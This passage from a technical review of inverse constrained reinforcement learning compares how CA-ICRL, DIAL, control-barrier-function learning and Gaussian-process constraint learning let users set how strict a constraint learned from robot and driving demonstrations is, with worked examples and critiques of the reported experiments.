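The user sets α in the forward step, and the inverse step contains no risk measure. (Xu and Liu also use the letter α in the inverse step, but for the weight on the mutual-information term.) If the chosen α differs from the demonstrator's, the learner can make its policy match the demonstrations only by changing the cost.

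Suppose a drone can take a short route beside a restricted strip or a long route that avoids the strip. On the short route, a gust pushes the drone into the strip in one run out of ten. Entering the strip costs 1, and the budget is 0.1, which is large enough for α to matter. The demonstrator applies the budget only to the average cost, which is 0.1 on the short route, so it flies that route.

The learner uses α = 0.1. Even if it starts with the true cost, the worst tenth of runs on the short route costs 1, ten times the budget, so its policy takes the long route. The demonstrator takes the short route and sometimes enters the strip, which the policy never does, so the inverse step lowers the cost of both and raises the cost of the long route. The policy can match the demonstrations only when the cost of entering the strip has fallen to 0.1, a tenth of its true value.

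If a violation has cost c and probability p no greater than α, the mean cost is pc and the CVaR is pc/α. A learner with α = 0.1 therefore overstates the risk tenfold compared with a demonstrator who uses the mean cost, and the inverse step compensates by shrinking c.

On the original route, the learner now behaves just like the demonstrator. But suppose someone moves the drone to a windier site, where gusts push it into the strip in three runs out of ten. The demonstrator would refuse the short route, because its average cost is now 0.3. The learner would allow it, because the worst tenth of runs still costs only 0.1. The learner could even fly through the strip on every run without exceeding its limit, so the more cautious setting allows more risk than the demonstrator would accept.

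The opposite mismatch makes the learned constraint too strict. If the demonstrator acts on α = 0.1 and takes the long route, a learner that limits average cost will choose the short one. The cost of the strip is already 1, the highest value that 1 − φ can take, so the inverse step has to raise the cost of the harmless airspace beside it. The drone will then avoid the short route even on a day without wind. Xu and Liu argue that human demonstrators are often risk-averse, so they want a risk-sensitive learner. Such a learner removes the error only if the user's α is close to the demonstrator's.

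## How can a user set the confidence that the learned constraint is strict enough?

The settings δ and α control how much risk a policy may take under a given cost function. They don't help a user who suspects that the cost function itself is wrong because it was learned from too few demonstrations. If the learned cost function wrongly permits a shortcut, the agent can take it even with a very cautious δ or α.

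Subramanian and colleagues designed confidence-aware ICRL (CA-ICRL) to let the user choose a confidence level λ. The method aims for the loosest constraint that is strict enough with probability λ, so that the agent gives up no more reward than the learner's uncertainty requires. It also helps the user decide whether to collect more demonstrations.

### Why the average estimate gives no assurance

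Some earlier methods, including Bayesian and variational versions of ICRL, represent the learner's uncertainty as a probability distribution over constraints. But they then use the mean of the distribution as the constraint, which discards that uncertainty.

Suppose eight people watch a recording of a lane change and all call it safe. As before, φ is the fraction of all people who would call it safe. If every value of φ seemed equally likely before the votes, the updated belief about φ is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown proportion. Its two parameters are the number of "safe" votes plus one and the number of "unsafe" votes plus one, which gives Beta(9, 1).

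The mean of Beta(9, 1) is 0.90, and the true fraction is at least that high with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61. If all eight people had called the lane change unsafe, the distribution would be Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.10, and the true fraction would be at least that high with probability of about 0.39. The probability that the mean is a cautious estimate therefore depends on the responses, and the user can't choose it.

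The mean can also stay the same as evidence accumulates. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.90, although the second is based on 98 votes and the first on eight.

### Using a low quantile instead

CA-ICRL replaces the mean with φ*, the value that the true φ reaches or exceeds with probability λ. This is the 1 − λ quantile of the Beta distribution. When every vote is favourable, the formula is simple. For n votes, it is:

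φ* = (1 − λ)^(1/(n + 1))

At λ = 90%, φ* is 0.1^(1/9), or 0.77, with eight votes and 0.98 with 98 votes. The table shows how φ* depends on the confidence level and the number of votes.

| Confidence λ | φ* after 8 favourable votes | φ* after 98 favourable votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 0.988 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.977 |

A lower φ* makes the constraint stricter, because the cost of a trajectory is 1 − φ*. With a budget of 0.05 and 90% confidence, the lane change has a cost of 0.23 after eight votes, which is over budget, and 0.02 after 98 votes, which is within it. More data has therefore loosened the constraint at the same confidence. The table also shows that at a low λ, such as 30% or 50%, φ* is higher than the mean, so the constraint is looser than the one the earlier methods would use.

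If the true minimum safe gap between two cars is 20 metres, a strict enough rule must require at least 20 metres. The paper's impact statement reverses this by describing a learned gap that the true minimum equals or exceeds 90% of the time, which would usually be too loose.

### Turning demonstrations into counts

A real learner has demonstrations instead of votes, so it needs another source for the two parameters. CA-ICRL uses a neural network that compares the trajectory in question with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1 per comparison. Subramanian and colleagues interpret these numbers as fractions of a vote for "feasible" and for "infeasible". The totals over all demonstrations replace the vote counts.

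With eight demonstrations, a trajectory that closely resembles all of them might get a full feasible vote from each, again giving Beta(9, 1). A trajectory that resembles none of them might get eight infeasible votes, giving Beta(1, 9) and a φ* of only 0.01 at 90% confidence. For an uninformative comparison, the network can output two numbers close to zero. Every demonstration is feasible by assumption, so an infeasible vote only means that the trajectory differs from something the demonstrator did.

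The network applies the same weights to every comparison, so the user can add demonstrations without changing it. Liu and colleagues call it a "deep set" network. This design makes the parameters grow as demonstrations accumulate, which reduces epistemic uncertainty. The score also applies to a whole trajectory, so feasibility doesn't have to be a product over steps, as it is in the method of Anwar and colleagues.

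Each demonstration adds at most one feasible vote, so a small dataset limits how feasible any trajectory can look. With a budget of 0.05, no trajectory can be within budget at 90% confidence with fewer than 44 demonstrations, however closely it matches them. At 70% confidence, the minimum is 23.

Training follows the usual alternation. In the likelihood from the first section, φ* takes the place of the indicator:

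P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) × φ*(τ) / Z

The inverse step can't sum over all trajectories to find Z, so it estimates how Z changes from the policy's own runs. Most Beta quantiles have no simple formula either, so the program looks them up in a table and estimates their gradients from small changes. As in the method of Anwar and colleagues, the forward step limits the average cost to a small budget. (The printed algorithm caps the average of φ* itself, which would favour infeasible trajectories, so it must mean 1 − φ*.)

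### Deciding whether there are enough demonstrations

A small dataset leads to a strict constraint, which keeps the policy's reward low. Subramanian and colleagues use this to tell the user when to stop collecting demonstrations. The user chooses λ and a reward target. The program infers a constraint, trains a policy under it and checks whether the policy reaches the target. If it doesn't, the user can record more demonstrations and run the program again, or keep the same demonstrations and accept a lower λ.

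They tried this on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that must not move too far backwards. With λ at 80%, they raised the reward target from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200 and found the smallest number of demonstrations needed to reach each target. Higher targets required more demonstrations.

This test doesn't examine the stopping rule's bias toward constraints that are too loose. A mistakenly loose constraint usually lets the policy get more reward, so it tends to end the search. A mistakenly strict one leads the user to collect more data, which gives the learner a chance to correct it. The constraint that the search returns may therefore deserve less confidence than λ.

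The problem is worst when the target is unrealistic. Suppose the best policy under the true constraint earns 1,800 and the user asks for 2,000. No amount of data will make the correct constraint pass, so if the search ends, the constraint it returns will permit something forbidden. If the program returns "no", there may be too few demonstrations, or no safe policy may be able to earn that much, and the program can't determine which.

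### What the experiments found

The main experiments covered seven tasks. Five used simulated robots with random noise in their movements, each with a limit on a single coordinate. For example, Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker had to keep their position at or above −3. The other two tasks used HighD motorway data. One required at least 20 metres between cars, and the other limited speed to 40 metres per second.

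Subramanian and colleagues used the same four baselines as Xu and Liu, including VICRL. They ran every experiment 50 times with different random seeds, far more than is usual in this field. They recorded the violation rate and, for runs without a violation, the reward.

With λ at 70%, CA-ICRL's violation rate was below 30% on every robot task except Biased Pendulum, where it was still lower than the baselines' rates. It also earned more reward than the baselines. On the two motorway tasks, it again did better than the baselines on both measures.

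Of the 112 comparisons with the baselines during and after training, 104 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven of the eight exceptions were on Biased Pendulum. In a separate comparison on Ant and Half-Cheetah, CA-ICRL also outperformed Gaurav's method for expected constraints.

CA-ICRL is more cautious than the other methods but earns more reward, partly because only runs without a violation count towards the reward. Subramanian and colleagues also attribute the result to early training, when the other methods start with a poor constraint and a reward-seeking policy, break the limit many times, and then have to unlearn that behaviour. CA-ICRL starts out cautious and needs fewer corrections.

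In the next experiment, on Walker with 150 demonstrations, both the violation rate and the reward fell as λ rose from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%. This is good evidence that λ controls caution. In the tasks tested, λ values between 70% and 80% best balanced few violations with high reward.

They also fixed λ at 80% and compared 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations. They included only VICRL as a baseline because the others don't learn a distribution over constraints. On Walker, CA-ICRL's violation rate eventually dropped below 20% in all three cases, and its reward increased with the number of demonstrations. The other robots showed the same pattern, except for Biased Pendulum, where the violation rate stayed high. Increasing the number to 20,000 improved results only slightly over 300.

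### Confidence is different from a violation rate

The confidence level describes the learned constraint, not the violation rate of the agent trained under it. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless treat a violation rate below 30% as a sign that the 70% confidence level works, and they interpret 80% confidence as a violation rate below 20%.

The claimed confidence and the violation rate are related in one direction. Suppose 70% of learned constraints are strict enough, as claimed, and agents always obey the constraints they have learned. Agents with strict enough constraints then never break the true limit, so the average violation rate is at most 30%, even if all the others break it on every run. A much higher rate would therefore be evidence against the claim, provided that the agents do obey.

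A low violation rate is much weaker evidence that the learned constraint is strict enough with the chosen confidence. If all 50 repeats on Half-Cheetah learned a limit of −3.2 instead of −3, but the robot rarely went that far back, it might break the true limit in only 10% of runs. The violation rate would look excellent even though none of the 50 constraints was strict enough. A test based on the violation rate is also very easy to pass when λ is low, because at 30% confidence it only requires a rate below 70%.

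A high violation rate can also be misleading. In Biased Pendulum, a cart balances a pole. The reward peaks at a position of −0.01, and the constraint forbids anything below −0.015. The noise in the robot tasks has a standard deviation of 0.2 per step, 40 times the distance between these two points. If the noise acts directly on the cart's position, a cart at −0.01 has a 49% chance of crossing the limit in a single step from noise alone. A learner could find exactly the right constraint and still have a high violation rate, because maximizing the reward puts the cart so close to the limit.

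### A separate quantile for every trajectory

The claim is about the whole constraint, which applies to all trajectories, but the quantile applies to one trajectory at a time. For a particular lane change, φ* is at or below the true φ with probability λ, but this doesn't mean that φ* is low enough for every lane change at once.

Suppose a road has ten quite different shortcuts and the learner's errors about them are independent. At λ = 70%, the probability that all ten values of φ* are low enough is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the errors always occurred together, the probability would be 70%. The actual probability is probably between the two, since one network scores all the trajectories. But the method gives each trajectory its own Beta distribution and doesn't model how the errors are related.

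The agent makes this worse because it looks for reward, so it will tend to find a forbidden shortcut that the learner has wrongly marked as feasible. If there are ten forbidden shortcuts and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrongly marked, there is a 97% chance that at least one will be.

A stricter quantile would fix the problem in the example. If ten bounds each hold with 97% confidence, they all hold together with at least 70% confidence, however their errors are related. After eight favourable votes, requiring 97% confidence for each bound would lower φ* from 0.87 to 0.68. But a robot has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the correction can't be based on their number. It would need a model of which errors tend to occur together.

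### Why the counts need not be accurate

Even for a single trajectory, the confidence guarantee depends on the vote counts. In CA-ICRL, the network outputs these counts, and training adjusts them to make the demonstrations more likely, whereas eight votes from eight people are real observations. The likelihood doesn't reward the network for getting the amount of evidence right.

Suppose the network halves φ* for every trajectory. The normaliser Z also halves, because every term in its sum contains φ*. Every P(τ) stays the same, so the learner can't determine from the demonstrations whether a lane change has a feasibility of 0.9 or 0.45. But the forward step treats these values very differently, because its budget is fixed.

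The network can also compensate for λ. Suppose the likelihood is highest when some trajectory has a φ* of 0.6. The network can produce this value with 3.5 feasible votes at 90% confidence or 0.36 feasible votes at 50% confidence, with no infeasible votes in either case. The apparent evidence differs by a factor of about ten, although the data and the fit are identical. A flexible enough network could therefore learn nearly the same constraint at both settings.

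In the Walker experiment, λ did change the agent's behaviour, so this doesn't happen completely. Two features of the design probably explain why. An untrained network gives lower values of φ* when λ is higher, so training starts from a stricter constraint. Each demonstration is also capped at one vote, which lowers the highest possible φ* as λ rises. With 150 demonstrations, it is 0.998 at 30% confidence and 0.985 at 90%. Both effects make the constraint stricter as λ rises, but neither ensures that a setting of 70% produces a strict enough constraint 70% of the time.

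A mathematical proof could assure a user that the learned constraint is strict enough. A related paper, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), presents two exploration algorithms with a proven sample complexity, a bound on how much data they need. Subramanian and colleagues prove no comparable result for λ, and they list as a limitation that there is no way to guarantee that the learned policy won't violate the true constraint.

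### A test with fresh demonstrations

Without a proof, there is a direct way to test the claim:

1. Choose a task with a known constraint, and train a demonstrator that obeys it.
2. Record a new set of demonstrations, run CA-ICRL at the chosen λ, and check whether the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one.
3. Repeat the second step many times with fresh demonstrations, and count how often the check succeeds.

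In this coverage test, the check should succeed in at least about 70% of the repeats when λ = 70%. With 100 repeats, a method whose true success rate is exactly 70% will usually succeed in 61 to 79 of them, so the test can expose a method whose real confidence is 40%. Repeating the test at several values of λ and with different numbers of demonstrations would show whether the real confidence matches λ or only rises with it.

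The lane-change votes pass this kind of test. Suppose that the true fraction of people who would call the manoeuvre safe is 0.75, and that each repeat asks eight new people. All eight say "safe" with probability 0.75⁸, or 0.10, and φ* at 90% confidence is then 0.77, which is too high. With any other result, φ* is at most 0.63. So φ* is low enough in 90% of the repeats, which matches the chosen confidence. The rate can be slightly lower at other true fractions, such as 88% at 0.77.

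The result changes if the votes aren't independent. Suppose the other seven people copy the first person's vote, but the learner still counts eight votes. With probability 0.75 they all say "safe" and φ* is too high, so the bound holds only 25% of the time, although the calculation still gives a confidence of 90%. Demonstrations can have the same problem. The robot demonstrations came from a trained program, and only from its runs that obeyed the constraint, so 150 of them may contain much less information than 150 independent observations.

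The test also needs a clear definition of "at least as strict". In the robot tasks, a trajectory either breaks the limit or doesn't, so its true feasibility is 0 or 1. If we compare the numbers directly, φ* is too high for every forbidden trajectory, because the quantile of a Beta distribution is always above 0. It would be better to compare what the two constraints forbid. On Half-Cheetah, we could find the position at which the learned constraint starts to rule out the robot's behaviour and check whether that position is at or above −3.

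Subramanian and colleagues ran 50 repeats with different random seeds in their experiments, but don't say whether the demonstrations also changed. If each repeat used new demonstrations, the repeats could be used to check whether the learned constraint is strict enough as often as the chosen confidence requires. That check would also need the number of constraints that were strict enough, which they don't report. They report averages and standard deviations of the violation rate and reward.

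The appendices include a calibration test of the network's feasibility predictions, not of the confidence that the learned constraint is strict enough. Subramanian and colleagues generated 500 trajectories on each robot task, half of them feasible, and sorted them into five groups by predicted feasibility. They then calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy across the groups. CA-ICRL had a smaller error than VICRL on four tasks and a similar one on Biased Pendulum.

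This test evaluates a trained network's predictions on many trajectories, and it doesn't measure how the learned constraint would vary with new demonstrations. A good score is also hard to interpret, because a cautious estimate should be deliberately too low. If φ* is a low quantile, more than 60% of the trajectories with a φ* of 0.6 should be feasible. Subramanian and colleagues describe the output they tested only as the probability that a trajectory is feasible, which could be φ* or the mean. If it was φ*, a perfect calibration score would mean the estimate wasn't cautious.

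The other appendices, which contain the significance tests and the experiments with more demonstrations, also don't include a count of how often the learned constraint was strict enough. Subramanian and colleagues repeat in the conclusion of their ICML 2024 slides that the learned constraints are at least as strict as the true ones with the desired confidence. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that raising λ made the agent break the constraint less often on the task where the researchers varied it.

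A full coverage test on the robots would take a lot of computation. CA-ICRL compares every trajectory from the policy with every demonstration, so it is slower than earlier methods and doesn't scale well to very large datasets. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average on a machine with two Nvidia A100 processors, and the motorway experiments took 95. A small gridworld with a known set of forbidden cells would need much less computation and would still show whether the claim holds in a simple case.

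### How later papers have used it

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 cite CA-ICRL or work on the same problem, but they don't include it in their experiments. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe it as related work, but their experiments use VICRL, the method of Anwar and colleagues, and a method that imitates the demonstrator without learning a constraint. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a way to reduce the risk of violations but object that it has to collect data by interacting with the environment, which can be unsafe. They compare their own method with others that learn from fixed datasets. *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules about how events unfold over time, uses TCL and the method of Anwar and colleagues as its constraint-learning baselines.

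Liu and colleagues discuss CA-ICRL at length in their survey and repeat the claim about confidence, but they give no new test of it, and three of them also wrote the CA-ICRL paper.

New tests would be useful because methods of this kind can perform very differently across sets of tasks. VICRL is the method most similar to CA-ICRL, since it also represents feasibility with a Beta distribution. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), VICRL achieved a low violation rate and a satisfactory reward on the HighD motorway tasks.

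Papadopoulos and Vouros tested VICRL on four simulated tasks with obstacles and boundaries, using 40 demonstrations that people recorded with a keyboard. On one navigation task, its average cost was 63, compared with 49 for an agent trained without a constraint. On another, it reduced the cost from 392 to about 5. On the two car tasks, its cost was far lower than the unconstrained agent's, but its reward was negative.

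CA-ICRL might do better than VICRL on these tasks, as it did in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments used limits on a single coordinate for the robots and on speed or distance for the cars, so they don't show how well λ controls strictness when the forbidden regions have more complicated shapes.

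## How can strictness be chosen when planning or moving to a new task?

A CA-ICRL user sets the confidence level λ before training and must retrain to try a different λ. Other methods learn once from the demonstrations which constraints are plausible, and the user decides later how cautious to be. A robot that needs a wide safety margin in one place and a narrow one in another can then use the same learned model for both.

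### Averaging over the worst part of a belief

Like CA-ICRL, *DIAL* (distribution-informed adaptive learning; Yoo and Seo, 2025) represents the learner's belief about a trajectory's feasibility φ with a Beta distribution. CA-ICRL scores the trajectory with a low quantile of this distribution, while DIAL uses the average over its lowest fraction α, which is a CVaR of the feasibility. This tail contains the learner's most pessimistic beliefs about a single trajectory, whereas the tail in UAICRL contains the runs with the highest cost.

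After eight favourable votes on a lane change, the belief is Beta(9, 1). The table shows the DIAL score for three tail fractions and the probability that the true φ is at least that high.

| Tail fraction α | DIAL score | Probability that the true φ is at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

DIAL's score is the mean when α = 1. When α = 0.1, it is 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the quantile that CA-ICRL uses at 90% confidence. DIAL is more cautious than CA-ICRL at matching settings because the average of a lower tail is never above the quantile where the tail begins. DIAL also can't be less strict than the mean, whereas CA-ICRL can be if the user picks a low λ.

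Like a chance constraint, a quantile does not measure how bad the worst cases are. If the learner's beliefs about two manoeuvres have the same 10% quantile, CA-ICRL gives both the same score at 90% confidence, while DIAL gives a lower score to the one with the worse tail.

### Training once, then choosing α

DIAL's inverse step resembles that of Anwar and colleagues but uses the CVaR score in place of φ. For each update, DIAL draws α at random between 0 and 1, so the network has to learn one Beta distribution that works at every level of caution.

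A penalty keeps each distribution close to a starting belief of Beta(0.1, 0.9), which has a mean of 0.1. As with CA-ICRL, halving every trajectory's score would leave the likelihood of the demonstrations unchanged, so the starting belief, rather than the demonstrations, sets the scale of the scores. The network computes the two Beta parameters from the trajectory alone, so nothing makes the distribution narrower as demonstrations accumulate. Its width is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the learner knows.

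The forward step trains the policy to visit as wide a variety of states as possible while keeping the average of one minus the score within a small budget. The program measures variety by the distance from each visited state to its fourth-nearest neighbour, which is large when the visits are spread out. For the robot tasks, the demonstrators were also trained to explore, with no goal. This makes the constraint easier to infer, because any place these demonstrators avoid may be forbidden, whereas a demonstrator heading for a goal avoids most places only because they are out of its way.

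For a new task, DIAL freezes the constraint network and starts from the exploring policy. The user supplies the new reward and a value of α, and DIAL then trains the policy with ordinary constrained reinforcement learning.

Yoo and Seo argue that adjusting α corrects for the demonstrator's attitude to risk. They recommend a low α if the demonstrations come close to the safety limit and a high α if they stay well away from it. The advice makes sense, but someone who doesn't know the constraint usually can't tell which case applies. A driver who always keeps a 30-metre gap could be driving right at a 30-metre limit or keeping a cautious margin above a 20-metre one.

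### What the DIAL experiments found

The transfer tests used four simulated control tasks. The baselines were the method of Anwar and colleagues and a method that learns a reward from the demonstrations. Each cell shows the average reward, then the average cost, over five training runs.

| Task | Cost limit | DIAL | Anwar and colleagues | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 92.9 / 0.41 | 36.2 / 0.64 | 74.2 / 4.26 |
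| CartPole | 5 | 693 / 3.66 | 694 / 86.1 | 695 / 99.4 |
| BasicNav | 10 | 213 / 4.32 | 210 / 74.7 | 215 / 98.7 |
| PointGoal | 25 | 10.6 / 20.3 | 7.1 / 27.5 | 13.3 / 34.3 |

Only DIAL met the limit on every task, and it lost little reward except on PointGoal. The costs are averages, so they don't show how often individual runs went over the limit. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the CVaR score, because DIAL also differs from Anwar and colleagues' method in its exploring policy and shared constraint.

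In a driving test at a simulated intersection, the demonstrations showed left and right turns, and the new task had a different destination and more aggressive traffic. The constraint limited speeding to 20% of time steps, tailgating to 20%, collisions to 5% and leaving the road to 10%. The learner knew the four events but had to infer how often a demonstrator was allowed to do each. The trained car reached its destination in about 80% of runs, and the other runs ended in traffic jams.

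In these tests, Yoo and Seo trained the demonstrators under the true costs and varied only the learner's α, not the demonstrators' caution. The results therefore show that α changes the agent's behaviour, but not that it corrects a demonstrator's bias.

### Who can run the grid search?

For each new task, Yoo and Seo chose α by grid search. They settled on 0.5 for every task except PointGoal, where they used 0.1. They don't state how they ranked the values.

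If Yoo and Seo ranked the values of α by reward, the search would favour loose constraints, because a higher α permits everything that a lower α permits and more. The choice of 0.1 for PointGoal is therefore surprising, although noisy training could explain it. If they ranked the values by the true cost, the search used information that a real user would lack. Someone who can measure the true cost can train on it directly instead of inferring a constraint. In one comparison, Yoo and Seo tune α until the inferred constraint looks most like the true one.

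A similar problem affects a newer method. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a network to give high scores to states that only the learner's agent visits and low scores to states that the demonstrator visits. States scoring above a cut-off count as unsafe. They then train a safety filter that changes the robot's intended action as little as possible while keeping the robot out of those states.

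The cut-off sets the strictness, and Yang and Sibai report that performance is highly sensitive to it. They used 0.6 on two tasks, 0.4 on a third and 0.3 on a fourth, and recommend choosing it by grid search on validation data. They report success rates and collision rates, and measuring collision rates requires knowing what counts as a collision. On a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), 17% of runs with the filter still ended in a collision, compared with 1.5% with a filter trained on true labels.

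Users without access to the true cost could set aside some demonstrations from the new task and check that the chosen setting permits them. This would catch a setting that is too strict but not one that is too loose, since a setting that permits everything would pass.

### When the robot itself changes

Strictness settings also can't make up for a change in how the robot moves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with proofs and experiments, that inverse constraint learning recovers the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures. The recovered set depends on the dynamics, the rules that govern how the robot moves.

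On a dry road, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A good driver is therefore never closer than 25 metres to a stationary obstacle at that speed, and the learner will infer a 25-metre rule. On an icy road, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres. A more cautious α might widen the margin, but α is applied to a belief learned on dry roads, which contains no information about ice.

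Methods that model the dynamics explicitly can in principle avoid this because they try to distinguish actions the robot couldn't take from those the demonstrator chose not to take.

### Where a demonstration touches the hidden limit

One way to make this separation is with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which Zhang and colleagues also use. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator minimises a known cost, such as path length. It obeys known limits on how the robot moves, and also an unknown limit g(x) ≤ 0 on its position. If small changes can't improve the path, then at each point xₜ:

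∇c(xₜ) + μₜ ∇g(xₜ) + (terms for the known limits) = 0

Here ∇c points in the direction that increases the cost fastest, and ∇g points in the direction that increases g fastest, towards the forbidden region. The multiplier μₜ is never negative, and it is zero unless the path touches the hidden limit, where g(xₜ) = 0.

Suppose a robot moves from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0), and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The straight route through (1, 0) would have a lower cost. At the middle point, ∇c is (0, 4), so moving the point down slightly would reduce the cost. If no known limit prevents this, the hidden limit must, so (1, 1) lies on its boundary. The equation then gives μ∇g = (0, −4), so the forbidden region lies directly below (1, 1).

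The algorithm does this for every point in three steps:

1. It sets μₜ to zero and checks whether the known limits alone can balance the equation. If they can't, the path must be touching the hidden limit there.
2. At each such point, it sets μₜ to 1 and solves for ∇g. This gives the right direction but not the true length, which doesn't matter for the shape of the boundary.
3. It checks whether any other direction would also balance the equation, and drops the point if one would.

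In a test with a simulated car, the algorithm correctly attributed the curve in one path to the car's limited turning speed. It can miss points where the path runs along a straight section of the boundary, because the demonstrator would have taken the same line without the boundary.

### From points on the boundary to a probability for a whole path

Chou and colleagues then fill in the boundary between the points with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of positions follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel determines how closely the values at two positions are related. The kernel here favours smooth functions. The training data are the points found above, where g is zero and its direction of increase is known. An extra penalty discourages functions that forbid a demonstrated state.

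The result is a mean and a standard deviation for g at every position. The standard deviation is small near the training points and large far from them, where little data supports the estimate.

The planner builds a tree of possible paths from the starting point. Before it adds a new point, it calculates the probability that g is at most zero at every point from the start to the new one, and rejects the new point if this probability is below the user's chosen level. The user can change that level for each plan without retraining.

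This joint calculation deals with a problem that CA-ICRL leaves open, because the kernel models how errors at different places are related.

### Results on the arm and the quadrotor

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-joint arm, with 50 demonstrations, and on a simulated quadrotor, with 25 demonstrations around a tree-shaped obstacle and 24 around two boxes. The table shows the percentage of states that the learned constraint misclassified, first using the mean of g and then using a margin of two standard deviations. The last column shows the results for an earlier method that approximates the forbidden region with a few boxes.

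| Task | Wrongly safe, mean | Wrongly unsafe, mean | Wrongly safe, with margin | Wrongly unsafe, with margin | Wrongly safe, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70.6 | 17.2 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 31.4 | 14.9 |
| Quadrotor, boxes | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 86.6 | 0 |

The Gaussian process was far more accurate than the earlier method on the arm and the tree. The earlier method was perfect on the two boxes because the researchers had specified that the obstacle consisted of two boxes. The Gaussian process's smooth kernel fit the boxes' sharp edges poorly because it didn't suit that constraint.

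On the arm, the margin removed nearly all of the dangerous errors but raised the share of states wrongly ruled out from under 1% to 71%. Chou and colleagues see this caution as an advantage because it keeps plans close to the demonstrated behaviour, but they also list it as a limitation.

For planning, they required a safety probability of at least 0.9. All five car plans and all six plans around the tree that they show avoided the true obstacles. This is encouraging, but eleven plans are weak evidence that 0.9 is accurate. If the true probability were 0.85 and the plans were independent, all eleven would succeed about one time in six. The demonstrations also came from an optimisation program, so they fit the assumption of local optimality much better than human demonstrations would.

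A successor, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), trains a Gaussian process in the same way, then uses its uncertainty to pick new starting points and goals that should lead the demonstrator to reveal the most about the constraint. A well-chosen demonstration can shrink the area that the learner has to avoid out of caution.

### Keeping every constraint that fits

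A Gaussian process needs points along most of the boundary, but a few demonstrations may be enough if the user knows the general form of the constraint, such as one or more boxes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) describe the constraint with a list of numbers, such as the positions of a box's sides, and find every list for which the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions.

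Their algorithm repeatedly finds the largest remaining block of such lists and sets it aside, stopping when none remain. They prove that the blocks cover every consistent constraint if the search ends, and that the search ends if the forbidden region is a union of boxes.

They then treat a demonstration as equally likely under every constraint it fits and impossible under the others, so it can only eliminate candidates. The probabilities of the surviving candidates therefore come from the prior, the belief held before seeing any demonstrations, which is uniform in the main experiments. In contrast, Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is also higher for constraints that forbid attractive behaviour nobody demonstrated.

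Suppose the demonstrations show the left, right and bottom sides of an obstacle standing on the floor, but not its top, which could be anywhere between 2 and 10 metres high. With a uniform prior, flying over at 8 metres is safe with probability 0.75. Chou and colleagues also try a prior that favours larger boxes in proportion to their size. The same flight is then safe with probability 0.63, and reaching 0.75 requires flying at 8.7 metres. Demonstrations that pass around the sides cannot determine which prior is right.

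### Trading length against safety, and learning on the way

The user can set a minimum probability of safety and ask for the optimal path that meets it. The planner searches for a path and a group of blocks together, so that the path is safe under every constraint in the group and the group's total probability reaches the minimum. Chou and colleagues prove that any path found this way meets the required probability under the belief, though a better path may exist. When the constraints or dynamics are too complicated for this method, they use a random sample of possible constraints, which does not provide the guarantee.

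A planner can also choose the safest path available, or minimise the cost divided by the probability of safety, instead of setting a minimum probability. With the second method, a path with cost 10 and a 0.5 probability of being safe scores 20, and one with cost 15 and a 0.9 probability scores 16.7, so the planner would take the second path.

The belief also changes while the robot moves. If a sensor detects a collision or a clear passage, the program discards every constraint that conflicts with that reading and plans again. This makes a moderate safety level more practical, provided that the robot can survive a collision.

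In one simulation, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past a partly known obstacle after a single demonstration. The quadrotor averaged 0.54 violations before reaching its goal, compared with 1.30 for a method that tries to satisfy as many randomly sampled constraints as it can and 9.10 for one that avoids only what is certainly forbidden. For flight through a maze, Chou and colleagues compared their planner with one that avoids everything possibly unsafe. The more cautious planner had a path cost of 6.29, about five times the 1.28 of theirs.

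In a test on a robot arm with seven joints, the program wrongly assumed there was a single box, and the arm hit a second one that the demonstrations had not revealed. No single box could explain the collision, so the program switched to two boxes and planned a new path. The program can make this correction only after the mistake, and it would not notice a wrong assumption that no sensor reading contradicts.

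The stated probabilities closely matched the simulated results. In the quadrotor example, the first plan satisfied 69% of the possible constraints. With the backup plans included, this implies an average of about 0.52 violations, and the measured average was 0.54. But the researchers drew the "true" constraints from the belief itself, so the test confirms that the program calculates correctly without showing that the prior describes real obstacles. For example, flying over at 8 metres would always fail in a warehouse where every shelf reaches the ceiling.

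### What each probability is about

The assumptions behind these methods differ, and so does the meaning of the number that the user sets.

| Method | What the user's setting controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CA-ICRL | Probability that one trajectory's score is low enough | The network's vote counts |
| DIAL | Share of pessimistic beliefs that the score averages over | The network's Beta distribution and its starting belief |
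| Gaussian process | Probability that the hidden limit permits every point of a planned path | The kernel, known dynamics and locally optimal demonstrations |
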